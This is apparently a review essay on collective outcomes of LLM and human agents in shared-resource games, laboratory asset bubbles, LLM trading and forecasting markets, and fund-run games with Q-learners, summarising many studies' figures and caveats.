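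In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent had to keep its own electricity running. It could store energy privately, add to the reserve, draw from it or switch off some of its own demand. It couldn't communicate with the others or see what they took. The reserve grew fastest when half full. Together, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from it.

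| Fastest possible regrowth per round | Outcome with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | all three preserved the reserve |
| 11 kWh | all three essentially preserved it |
| 10 kWh | all three drew it down too far |
| 9.17 kWh | the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs |

The agents could have avoided draining the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single planner could preserve it at every level of scarcity, and that purely selfish agents could too if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, selfish agents would drain it, much as the language models did. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. The agents behaved as if they gave too little weight to their own future supply, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were impatient, misunderstood how the reserve regrew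 or failed to coordinate.

More reasoning could help with any of these. At the greatest scarcity, the researchers repeated the test with the models set to a higher reasoning effort. They measured the reserve's average shortfall below the level at which it regrows fastest. The shortfall dropped from 46% to 10% for Gemini, rose from 39% to 46% for GPT, which could be due to chance, and stayed at 58% for Grok. These results, from ten runs for each model and setting, are good evidence that extra reasoning can prevent depletion but often doesn't.

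### Capable agents working for selfish users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups. They asked six models to write "collective" and "exploitative" strategies as computer programs, which then played in groups of up to 256.

One of the three games involved a shared resource that regrows. Each player earns 2 points a round for 20 rounds if everybody shows restraint, but 4 points in the first round and nothing afterwards if everybody takes as much as possible. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's programs achieved the best possible result at every group size, and only when every prompt asked for a collective strategy. When most prompts asked for exploitation, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini all came close to the worst possible result, while the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better.

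Willis and colleagues conclude that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put individual gain first. But part of the difference may be that newer models follow instructions better, since Mistral's programs were almost the same whichever strategy the prompt requested. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was a clear exception in a different game, where players chose whether to contribute to a common fund. It achieved good results even when every prompt asked for exploitation.

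GPT-5 Mini failed in a way that resembles El Farol. In a game where half the players had to contribute to prevent a disaster, some of its programs followed a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, and punished everyone who didn't follow it. The prompt had said that players couldn't rely on such schedules, and the other programs had no information about this one. The results were very bad in groups of 16 or more.

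Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and prompt had earned the most. In the regrowing-resource game, collective strategies prevailed in all 100 simulations with groups of four, and the final populations captured 73% of the possible gain over the worst outcome. In groups of 64, exploitative strategies, nearly always written by Claude, prevailed every time, and the final populations captured 5% of the possible gain.

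Group size matters partly because a greedy player does less visible damage in a large group. If one player takes the maximum while everyone else shows restraint, the next round's stock is 16% smaller in a group of four but only 0.8% smaller in a group of 64. A small group is also more likely to consist entirely of restrained players, who then earn far more than players in other groups, so others copy them. Players in this simulation adapt by copying strategies that earn more, and in large groups this copying destroys the resource.

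## Do human traders stop making bubbles once they have experience?

Traders who have lost money in a crash have a reason to sell earlier next time, so they might learn to avoid bubbles. Economists have mostly tested this in a laboratory market that Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) introduced in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*.

### A market where anyone can work out the value

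Each trader starts with some cash and some shares, and can buy and sell for a fixed number of periods, usually 15. After each period, every share pays the same random dividend. All traders know the possible amounts and their probabilities. After the last dividend, the shares are worth nothing.

The fundamental value of a share is therefore the average dividend times the number of dividends still to come. Shachat and Wang (2014), in *Are You Experienced?*, used dividends of 0, 0.8, 2.8 and 6 pesos, each equally likely, which average 2.4. In period 10 of 15, six dividends remain, so a share is worth

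6 × 2.4 = 14.4 pesos

The share's value starts at 36 pesos and falls by 2.4 each period. Cautious traders might pay a little less because the dividends are uncertain, but they have no reason to pay more if they plan to keep the share.

Traders in this market know the end date and final value, as backward induction requires. Yet Smith and colleagues saw bubbles in 14 of 22 experiments. Prices typically start below fundamental value, climb well above it while that value is falling, and crash near the end.

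In *Bubbles and Experience*, Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2003) printed the asset's value for every period in the instructions, so traders didn't have to calculate it. Prices in one group still rose to more than twice that value.

### What repetition teaches

Smith and colleagues found that prices came close to fundamental value early on in only four experiments, all with experienced traders. Shachat and Wang studied this learning by taking 18 groups of nine students through three identical markets. Ten groups traded in all three markets in one session, and the other eight traded in one market a week. The table gives average overpricing in the last ten periods, as a percentage of the average fundamental value:

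| | First market | Second market | Third market |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one session | 64% | 32% | 9% |
| One a week | 79% | 20% | −5% |

The bubbles had almost disappeared by the third market. But the students kept underpricing the shares in the early periods, no matter how often they repeated the market. They had apparently learned to avoid a bubble without fully understanding what the shares were worth.

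Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) confirmed that experience reduces bubbles in experimental asset markets. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, they ran 166 new markets with 1,544 participants to check 17 claims from four well-known studies. Only three of the 14 results that the original studies had reported as statistically significant held up.

### How many experienced traders does a market need?

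Real markets mix experienced traders with beginners, so Dufwenberg and colleagues tested mixed groups. Six students traded in three markets of ten periods each, and the asset paid a dividend of 0 or 20 cents each period. Before a fourth market, the researchers replaced two or four of the students with newcomers who had been waiting in another room. Everyone knew how many newcomers there were.

When about 30 people guessed the result at a conference in 2002, only four expected the experienced traders to prevent bubbles in either kind of group. The researchers hadn't expected it either. They measured how closely prices followed fundamental value on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect fit. These are the averages over five sessions of each kind:

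| Experienced traders in round 4 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of six | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Two of six | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Dufwenberg and colleagues concluded in the published version (2005) that even a minority of experienced traders substantially reduces bubbles. The individual sessions support this less strongly than the averages do. In two of the five sessions with only two experienced traders, prices followed fundamental value closely from the first round. In another two, prices never followed it closely, even before the newcomers arrived. So only one group clearly learned to price the shares and kept doing so after four newcomers joined. The evidence is better for sessions with a majority of experienced traders, where three groups did this.

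The experienced traders also made money from the newcomers. When they were in the minority, they earned an average of $9.10 in the fourth market, compared with $6.97 for the newcomers. Many said afterwards that they had tried to exploit the newcomers. Their profits didn't come with wider price swings, which fits Friedman's view better than De Long and colleagues' model.

### Bubbles come back when conditions change

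Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008), in *Thar She Blows*, tested whether experienced traders' learning carried over to a different market. When they gave much more cash and more uncertain dividends to traders whose prices had settled at fundamental value, bubbles returned. Other groups traded under these conditions from the start, and bubbles occasionally appeared even in their third session. Hussam and colleagues conclude that experience eliminates bubbles only if conditions stay much the same.

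Shachat and Wang repeated the test with some of the best earners from their earlier groups, about four weeks after their first session. They mixed people from different groups, introduced a dividend that was usually small but sometimes 9.8 pesos, and changed the starting holdings. Traders' cash went from about half the value of their shares to nearly twice that value. All six new groups produced bubbles, although their members had already been through three markets. The bubbles were smaller among those who had originally traded once a week.

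The researchers made all the changes at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Extra cash lets people pay higher prices, and strangers may not trust one another to price the shares correctly. Either could cause a bubble even among people who fully understand dividends.

Laboratory dividends are also unusually simple. Kimbrough and Jaworski (2014) linked dividends to the profits of a firm that sold goods in a second market. In some markets a profit-maximising program ran the firm, and in others a person did, which made the firm's behaviour harder to predict. When a person ran the firm, experience reduced bubbles less than it had in earlier experiments. Incentives matter too. James and Isaac (2000) found that bubbles survived repetition when traders earned rewards for beating the average, as fund managers often do.

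New traders can also keep bubbles going. In *Bubbles and Experience*, Xie and Zhang ran a series of markets and kept bringing in newcomers, who made up one third or two thirds of the traders. By the third market, bubbles had not shrunk significantly.

This seems to contradict Dufwenberg and colleagues, and a shortage of experienced traders can't easily explain the difference. If a random third of the traders leave before each new market, 44% of those in the third market have been there from the start, compared with 33% in Dufwenberg and colleagues' groups with two experienced traders. But their groups had three markets to settle before any newcomers arrived, and that calm period may matter as much as having experienced traders.

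An AI developer could avoid part of this problem by giving every new trading agent the records of earlier crashes. But a change in market conditions would still be new to all the agents and would reach them all at once.

Experience also seems to help less when people only forecast prices, as in the Amsterdam experiments. Kopanyi-Peuker and Weber (2018), in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, found that bubbles persisted when people repeated these markets. One likely reason is that forecasters, unlike traders, can't profit from recognising a bubble early.

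### Do professionals do better?

For *Bubbles and Financial Professionals* (2020), Weitzel, Huber and colleagues recruited traders, fund managers and other finance professionals. In the main experiment, 294 professionals traded in 38 markets and 384 students traded in 48. The researchers avoided Smith and colleagues' design because earlier work had attributed part of its mispricing to the asset's falling fundamental value.

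Two versions of the market encouraged bubbles, one by giving traders a lot of cash at the start and the other by adding cash as trading went on. Professionals produced bubbles in a quarter of these markets. They produced none in two other versions, one where traders had little cash and one where they could sell short. Students had more and larger bubbles than the professionals in the first two versions but did about as well in the other two.

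Whether a bubble formed depended on both the traders and the conditions. Limiting cash or allowing short sales made students almost as reliable as professionals at avoiding bubbles, while plenty of cash led some professionals to create them.

Four professionals and four students trading together priced assets about as well as professionals alone, which supports the idea that experienced traders can steady a mixed market. Scores on a test of cognitive skills didn't explain the professionals' advantage, so Weitzel and colleagues think it probably came from their experience in real markets.

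### Confusion or doubt about others

A trader might pay 20 pesos for a share worth 14.4 because she is confused about its value, or because she knows the value and expects to resell the share at 25 to someone who is confused. Teaching her about dividends would remove the confusion, but the expectation of reselling would remain unless she also came to believe that the other traders understood the asset.

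Some of the mispricing must come from confusion. Lei, Noussair and Plott found in 2001 that large bubbles can form even when people can't resell the shares they buy. Without resale, a buyer earns only the dividends, so it makes little sense to pay more than those are likely to bring in, whatever other traders think.

Bosch-Rosa, Meissner and Bosch-Domènech (2015), in *Cognitive Bubbles*, tested 352 people and then set up separate markets for those with high and low scores. One test directly checked backward induction. A person and a computer take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 60 wins. A person who brings the total to 49 can always win, because the computer must then leave it between 50 and 59, within one move of 60. The same reasoning leads back through 38, 27 and 16 to 5, so a person who starts with 5 can always win.

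Each market had seven traders, either all from the top 30% of scorers or all from the bottom 30%. In the six low-scoring markets, prices differed from fundamental value by an average of 70% of the asset's average value. In the nine high-scoring markets, the figure was 8%, and none had a bubble.

The traders' forecasts help explain this. Low scorers tended to expect the latest price to last for the rest of the market, even though the shares would soon be worthless. A speculator knowingly riding a bubble would have forecast a crash instead. High scorers forecast prices close to fundamental value from the start and hardly changed their forecasts.

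This is strong evidence that confusion causes many laboratory bubbles. It doesn't show what one able trader would do in a confused market, because Bosch-Rosa and colleagues never mixed the two groups. In the working paper, they wrote that their result cast doubt on how relevant such experiments are. In the abstract of the published version (2017), they were more cautious and concluded only that traders' cognitive ability strongly affects how efficient prices are.

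Other studies looked for the effects of uncertainty about other traders. According to Bosch-Rosa and colleagues, Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2014) showed that bubbles are reduced when traders know that the others have also had training. Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2017) had people trade with computers. A person who knows that the computers will price the asset correctly has no uncertainty about the other traders, so any remaining error is her own. They concluded that confusion and uncertainty about others both contribute to mispricing.

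However, two of the studies above found no sign that doubt mattered. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues told the traders in six of their high-scoring markets that everyone there had scored above average, but didn't tell the traders in the other three. Prices stayed close to fundamental value in all nine. Weitzel and colleagues put professionals and students in the same room without telling them who was in which market, and this didn't affect prices either.

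These results are compatible if public knowledge helps only when traders would otherwise have doubted each other's understanding. Able students might have assumed that the others could also work out the asset's value, though Bosch-Rosa and colleagues think it unlikely that such beliefs explain their result. Even a trader who understands the asset can have a good reason to overpay for it if they doubt that the others do. But the experimental results conflict on how often that doubt matters, and there is stronger evidence that confusion matters.

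### Arbitrage bots among people

Programs that trade alongside people could correct some of the human traders' errors. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, tested this with two related shares. Share A paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 units of cash in each of ten periods, or 24 on average. Share B always paid 24 more than A. With t dividends left, A was therefore worth 24t and B 48t, so their prices should have differed by exactly 24t.

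Suppose five dividends remain, so A is worth 120 and B is worth 240. One person offers to sell A for 150, and another offers to buy B for 290. A bot that buys A and sells B receives 140 more than it pays. It will owe 120 more in dividends on B than it collects on A, so it keeps 20 whatever the dividends turn out to be.

This trade tends to raise the price of A and lower the price of B. That narrows the gap but moves A further from its fundamental value. The bot would not trade if A cost 160 and B cost 280, even though both would be 40 above their fundamental values.

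Angerer and colleagues compared markets without a bot to markets with one of three kinds of bot. The first took such opportunities immediately, and the second waited until people had taken four further actions. The third also made its own offers. For example, if a person offered 150 for A, the bot might offer 250 for B. If anybody accepted, the bot would immediately sell A to the first person for 150 and make the same profit of 20.

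All three bots brought the gap closer to its correct size, but only the bot that made its own offers also brought prices closer to fundamental value. So trading quickly and without error wasn't enough to correct a shared mispricing, and the result depended on how the bot took part in the market.

The bots' profits came out of the human traders' earnings and never exceeded 30% of the value of one trader's starting holdings, or about 3% each if nine people shared the loss equally. Each market had only one bot, and it followed fixed rules, so the experiment provides no evidence about bots that learn or compete with one another.

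People's expectations about trading programs might also affect bubbles. Farjam and Kirchkamp found in 2018 that people mispriced assets less when they thought they might be trading with programs. Angerer and colleagues, by contrast, delayed the third bot's offers to make the bot harder to notice.

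## Do language-model traders make or prevent bubbles?

Other researchers have filled whole markets with LLM agents rather than adding one bot to a market of people. The agents read much the same instructions as people do, write down their plans and choose their own orders or forecasts. In some of these markets, prices stay close to fundamental value, but in others they rise to more than ten times that value, as they did among the Amsterdam students.

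### Markets that stayed calm

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had 20 copies of one model trade a single stock with each other for 30 rounds. Each copy started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. The researchers bought back every share for 14 at the end. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share was worth 14 in every round.

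The study ran three markets for each of six models and compared them with 19 human markets. It measured mispricing as the average squared gap between the price and 14. The square root of that average gives the typical size of the gap.

| Traders | Mean squared mispricing | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 2.4 |
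| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| People | 429.8 | 20.7 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro traders priced the asset too low, so their error wasn't a bubble. Grok-2 traders produced a small bubble and a crash, while the price among GPT-3.5 traders kept rising without crashing. Even GPT-3.5's pricing error was only a quarter as large as that of human traders. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who had 20 seconds to enter their orders in each round.

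### Following the crowd, or ignoring it

Bubbles can also grow because traders ignore what they know and copy each other. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon for this behaviour by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals.

An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Agents trade one at a time, and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50, and a program updates it after every trade.

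In the first version, every trader has a signal and the program sets prices accordingly, so a trader always does best to follow its signal. If the first trader buys, for example, the program raises the price to 70. A second trader with a bad signal then values the asset at 50 and should sell, while one with a good signal values it at about 84 and should buy.

In the second version, the program puts the chance that anybody has news at only 15%, so it treats most trades as noise. After two purchases, it has raised the price to only about 58. A third trader who knows that the news is real values the asset at about 69, even with a bad signal, and so should follow the crowd and buy.

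The models followed their signals in 61% of decisions in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. In the second version, the models never followed the crowd, although that would have been the better choice in more than a third of their decisions. Hansen and Lee nevertheless call the models' reliance on their signals rational.

Their written reasoning explains why. In nearly two thirds of cases, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone, as 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one session of the first version, four sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. Two agents were willing to buy even with a bad signal. One explained that 15.52 was below 30, ignoring the four sales, which were strong evidence that the asset was worthless. Trades like this dampen price movements, including movements towards the true value.

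Hansen and Lee then told the models, round by round, when following the crowd was the best choice. In the second version, the models now followed it in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Telling a model only that it was a profit-maximising professional had changed very little. Training agents on their actual profits would presumably also teach them to follow the crowd when doing so is profitable, so a firm's trained agents might herd more than the unadvised models did in these tests.

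The calm also depended on familiar wording. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the models sold on good news and bought on bad news in about a quarter of their decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved as before.

This experiment can't produce the kind of bubble in which traders buy an overpriced asset to resell it, because nobody can resell anything.

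### The same share, priced much worse

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used the same share, starting cash and interest rate as Henning and colleagues, but shortened the market to 20 rounds. They told the models outright that the share was always worth exactly 14. They tested 14 models, with 20 copies in each market.

Six of the models had a typical miss of 0.6 or less, while GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B had typical misses of more than 10 (mean squared mispricing of 106 and 113.8). Newer models were often but not always better. Llama 3.3 70B's mean squared mispricing was 0.05, far below Llama 3.1 70B's, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 27.3, worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18.5.

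DeepSeek V3 had the best score, at 0.001. But the portfolios of its 20 copies stayed equal in value to four decimal places, so they probably hardly traded. In rounds without a trade, Ouyang and Sui used the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer as the price. Identical agents that agree on a value and don't trade will get a perfect score, but that score doesn't show whether they would correct another trader's mistake.

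Two of the models also appeared in Henning and colleagues' study, and both did about 35 times worse in Ouyang and Sui's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0.54 to 18.5, and GPT-4o from 0.79 to 27.6. Ouyang and Sui stated the share's value more plainly than Henning and colleagues did, so the agents' not knowing it can't explain the worse results.

Several other differences could be responsible. Henning and colleagues warned their agents that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might fetch only 14, and gave a worked example. They also kept orders within a set range around the last price. Ouyang and Sui's prompt listed only the last three rounds of prices, which might make a recent rise look more important than it was. We can't tell which differences mattered without a study that changes them one at a time. But if details like these can move GPT-4o's typical miss from about 1 to about 5, we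 can't infer much from a single test about how the model would behave elsewhere.

Ouyang and Sui's highest figure is only about a quarter of the human one, although the human markets had ten more rounds in which a bubble could form. Their results are therefore compatible with models making smaller bubbles than people do in this kind of market, but they contradict the stronger claim that models reliably price near fundamental value.

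### Buying what they called overpriced

Ouyang and Sui's agents also forecast prices, and they tended to extend recent trends. After a 10% rise in the last round, the return they expected over the next ten rounds was about 4 to 6 percentage points higher, even though they had been told the shares' underlying value never changed. They acted on their forecasts more readily than human investors usually do. They were also slightly more likely to sell when their shares had risen in price, which should slow a rise.

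To find out why agents bought at high prices, Ouyang and Sui had a language model score the agents' written plans and notes from 0 to 1 on 20 kinds of reasoning. In rounds with a price above 14, the score for buying an overpriced share in order to resell it was about 0.2 higher than in other rounds. The score for following momentum was higher by almost as much.

Part of this increase is automatic, because an agent has little reason to call a share overpriced when it isn't. Still, some agents recognised the overpricing and bought anyway because they saw a reason to join the runaway buying.

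Ouyang and Sui then gave every agent added instructions that encouraged or discouraged one habit of thought. They don't give a unit for the results, but the figures look like average prices, with a baseline of 17.0. Encouraging agents to chase momentum raised the figure to 22.3, and discouraging it lowered the figure to 15.4. All 20 discouraging prompts lowered the figure, and nine of the drops were larger than chance would easily explain. But all 20 were compared with the same baseline, so if it happened to be high, every one of those prompts would look useful.

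Instructing agents to be more averse to losses, which economists usually count as a bias, lowered the figure to 14.1. That was closer to 14 than any other instruction brought it, including those meant to correct biases.

### Fifteen models in the forecasting market

Saxena and colleagues put language models into the 2008 version of the Amsterdam forecasting experiment, with its fundamental value of 60 and its limit of 1,000 on forecasts. The researchers counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Of the 15 models, five formed bubbles:

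| Six forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average overpricing in all runs | Periods from start to peak | Periods until price halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2008) | 5 of 6 | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 617% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 608% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 |

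The models' bubbles grew faster than the human ones, and all except o3's took longer to deflate. Three other models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. The remaining seven formed no bubbles, but nearly all made systematic forecasting errors.

GPT-4o Mini was in this last group, although it was one of the worst models in Ouyang and Sui's markets. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the definition of a bubble. Five times fundamental value would be 70 in their market, and three rounds above 70 would push the mean squared mispricing past 470, more than four times GPT-4o Mini's figure. Its typical error was still larger when it traded (about 74% of fundamental value) than when it only forecast (about 33%). The growing amount of cash in the trading market might explain this difference, since plentiful cash also encourages bubbles among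 human traders.

Saxena and colleagues think models form bubbles if they are capable enough to recognise an accelerating trend and willing to extend it boldly, but not capable enough to settle on fundamental value. The best evidence that recognising the trend matters comes from Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without a reasoning step. It formed no bubbles in 40 runs without reasoning and formed one in all 20 runs with it. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the model to look for accelerating trends, bubbles appeared in 52% of 40 runs. So reasoning probably causes bubbles in this model partly by making it better at extending a trend.

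The second part is less well supported. It comes from a comparison of 15 models that differ in many ways, and o3, a strong reasoning model for its time, formed a bubble in every run.

More reasoning seems to have the opposite effect in bubble games, where players take turns deciding whether to buy an overpriced asset in the hope of reselling it. According to Ouyang and Sui, Cartea and colleagues (2026) found that greater reasoning effort made language models less likely to buy, but did not stop them altogether. The two results may be compatible, because a player in a bubble game benefits from asking who will buy next and reasoning back from the end, while a forecaster earns money by predicting the next price and so benefits from understanding the trend.

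### When different models share a market

In Saxena and colleagues' study, nearly every model behaved consistently when all six agents were copies of it. The researchers then built a market from six different models. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, had always made bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, and the other four (Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini, Gemma and R1-Llama) never had.

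This mixed market produced a bubble in 26 of 50 runs. In 15 runs, the price stayed close to 60 or moved little, and in the other nine it fluctuated without a bubble. Six of the bubbles came only after 25 fairly calm periods.

The two bubble-prone models probably couldn't have done this alone. If two agents follow the strong-trend rule from Anufriev and Hommes's model and the other four always forecast 60, the price equation implies that swings shrink by about 36% each period. Swings grow only if at least five of the six agents follow the rule.

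Language models may extend trends more steeply than this rule does, but Saxena and colleagues also have more direct evidence of amplification. The price rose well above 660. It could not have reached that level if Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had always forecast 60, even if the other four had forecast the maximum of 1,000. These two models, the steadiest on their own, must have changed their forecasts and helped the bubbles grow. They amplified the disturbance compared with fixed-rule fundamentalists in their place.

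Henning and colleagues ran three markets that mixed their six models, with four copies of each. Prices stayed near fundamental value in two of the markets, and the third had a clear bubble. Three runs are too few to estimate how often mixed markets produce bubbles. Even if only one in ten did, there would be a 27% chance of seeing at least one bubble in three runs. The agents gained little from competing. Each model's average final portfolio was between 669 and 690, and an agent that never traded could expect about 674.

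Ouyang and Sui ran markets in which half the traders used one model and half used a steadier one. Compared with markets where every trader used the same model, this halved mean squared mispricing for GPT-4o Mini, to 53, but reduced it only from 114 to 100 for Llama 3.1 70B. Adding a steadier model sometimes helps, but developers can't assume that it will.

### Why a correct forecaster gives up

Saxena and colleagues studied this change by placing one steady model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend.

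That was the right decision for each of them because, like the human forecasters, none could gain by being the only one to forecast the fundamental value. A forecaster who predicts 60 earns nothing once the price reaches 67, and a single forecaster out of six can't bring the price back down.

The two models adapted differently. GPT-5 Mini first blended fundamental value with the trend and later relied on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash wrote out what it thought the others would forecast and based its own forecast on that. The table compares their markets with one where the sixth agent was another Qwen3-14B. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points:

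| Sixth agent | Its points per period | Average for the other five | Periods from start to peak | Periods until price halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash made the market more volatile and GPT-5 Mini made it less so. They base this on how sharply the bubbles rose and fell, but don't report a significance test for the difference. The rise was only about half a period shorter with Gemini-3-Flash than with a sixth Qwen.

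The ranking is reversed if we judge the bubbles by how long they lasted. The time from the start until the price had halved was about 12 periods with Gemini-3-Flash, 15 with another Qwen and 18 with GPT-5 Mini. Gemini-3-Flash, the cleverer forecaster, made bubbles sharper but also shorter. Neither it nor GPT-5 Mini prevented bubbles, which occurred in every run with five Qwens. A further comparison, using a sixth agent that always forecast 60, would show how much the market lost when these models gave up their original forecast.

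Saxena and colleagues also say that Gemini-3-Flash exploited the less sophisticated agents. That claim seems too strong, because one forecaster's earnings in this market don't come out of another's. The Qwens earned only 18 points less alongside Gemini-3-Flash than alongside GPT-5 Mini.

The difference in earnings still affects which agents people would choose to run. GPT-5 Mini slowed the bubble and earned less than the trend followers around it, while Gemini-3-Flash earned more than they did. An owner choosing between the two forecasters on profit would run Gemini-3-Flash.

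The same incentive would give an owner acting alone less reason to use calming prompts, at least where agents are paid for predicting the next price. Ouyang and Sui gave each prompt they tested to every agent in the market, and they suggest that regulators could require such instructions.

### Did the models remember the answer?

These experiments are well known, so accounts of them may be in the models' training data. Saxena and colleagues checked by showing each model the instructions and asking which experiment they came from and what it found. They also searched the agents' explanations for words that suggested familiarity with the experiment. Five models (o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and both Gemini Flash models) showed signs of prior exposure to the experiment or its result.

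Saxena and colleagues argue that this knowledge doesn't explain their main results. None of the models guessed that bubbles would reach nearly 1,000, and o3 formed bubbles even though it recognised the experiment. But all three models that priced at or near 60 were among the five that showed signs of knowing the experiment, and none of the other ten came as close. Remembering it may therefore have helped keep prices steady, though it wasn't enough on its own. The three are also relatively capable models, so they could instead have calculated 60 from the dividend and interest rate in the instructions.

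Gemini-3-Flash used outside knowledge in the market with five Qwens too. Its explanations sometimes mentioned the price equation, which the instructions leave out. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from descriptions of the experiment in its training data, and it might do less well in an unfamiliar market.

Even if a model doesn't remember a particular experiment, these tests are easier than real investing, because dividing a known average dividend by a known interest rate is a textbook exercise. A real company's average future dividend is unknown, so models that agree on a value of 14 in the laboratory could disagree widely about a real share, or all make the same mistake. To separate calculation from recall, researchers could disguise the experiment and make the share's value harder to work out.

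The groups were also small, with six forecasters or at most 24 traders, and none included both people and language models. The newest model in the four studies was Gemini-3-Flash, from late 2025. More capable models may well calculate fundamental value more reliably, but that would help less in a mixed market, where even the steadiest models in these studies stopped forecasting fundamental value.

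## When each agent's safe response is to withdraw

The language models in the forecasting markets had to keep forecasting, but in most real markets an agent that sees danger can also leave. Leaving protects that agent but often makes things worse for those who remain, which gives them a reason to leave too. Each investor in a run can choose to stay, unlike a fund that has to sell to repay its lenders, but leaving can still be the sensible choice.

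### What it costs to stay

Anand and colleagues tested AI investors in a game about a mutual fund. Fifty investors hold one share each, and 30 of them decide today whether to redeem, which means returning the share for cash. The other 20 always stay. To pay those who redeem, the fund has to sell investments at a discount, and the investors who stay bear that loss. Each of them later receives

(N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W) × R1 × R × θ

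N is the number of investors and W is the number who redeem. R1 is what a share pays today. λ is the extra assets the fund must sell to raise each dollar. R is the return on the fund's investments in the best case. θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1. In the main experiment, N is 50, R1 is $1, λ is 0.25 and R is 2.

Suppose θ is 0.6. If five others redeem, staying pays an investor (50 − 6.25)/45 × 1.2, or about $1.17, which is more than the $1 from redeeming. If 29 others redeem, staying pays (50 − 36.25)/21 × 1.2, or about $0.79. An investor therefore does better to stay if fewer than 20 others redeem, and to redeem if more than 20 do.

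This makes "everyone stays" and "everyone who can redeem does" both Nash equilibria. The same is true whenever θ is between 0.50 and about 0.76. Below that range, redeeming pays more even if nobody else leaves. Above it, staying pays more even if all 29 others leave. The upper end of the range rises with the fund's cost of selling, from 0.54 when λ is 0.05 to 0.97 when λ is 0.35.

In a full run at a θ of 0.6, the 30 investors get $1 each instead of $1.20, and the other 20 get $0.75. The total falls from $60 to $45. Yet nobody made a mistake, given what the others did, because if one of the 30 had stayed in while the rest withdrew, that investor would have received only $0.79.

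### Learners that avoid the stove

Anand and colleagues first had 30 Q-learners play the game repeatedly, with a fund that always paid what the formula specified. In every simulation, the Q-learners all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who thought each of the others was flipping a coin would choose the same threshold. The learners avoided runs across most of the range where one was possible.

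The researchers then added default risk. The fund earned its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who stayed. Staying was worth the same on average as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave the same way. But the Q-learners redeemed far more often. They kept redeeming up to a θ of about 0.85, although staying is the better choice above 0.76 whatever the others do.

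The learning rule explains why. The latest payoff makes up 10% of each new estimate. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying is worth $1.60 on average. An investor that has learned this and then sees five defaults in a row lowers its estimate to $0.94, less than the $1 from redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is one in 3,125, but over hundreds of thousands of training episodes this is almost certain to happen.

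From then on, the investor redeems, staying only when it experiments at random. It does this less and less as training goes on, so it has few chances to discover that it was just unlucky. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. The investor's redemptions also reduce what the others earn by staying.

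Slower learning only delayed the problem. When defaults returned 75 cents instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the Q-learners no longer redeemed in cases where staying was clearly better. The size of the worst loss therefore strongly affected their behaviour, although it should have made no difference.

Human traders who had been through a crash also became more cautious, and their bubbles shrank. In a run, caution causes the damage, so whether experience helps depends on whether the safe action is to stop buying or to withdraw.

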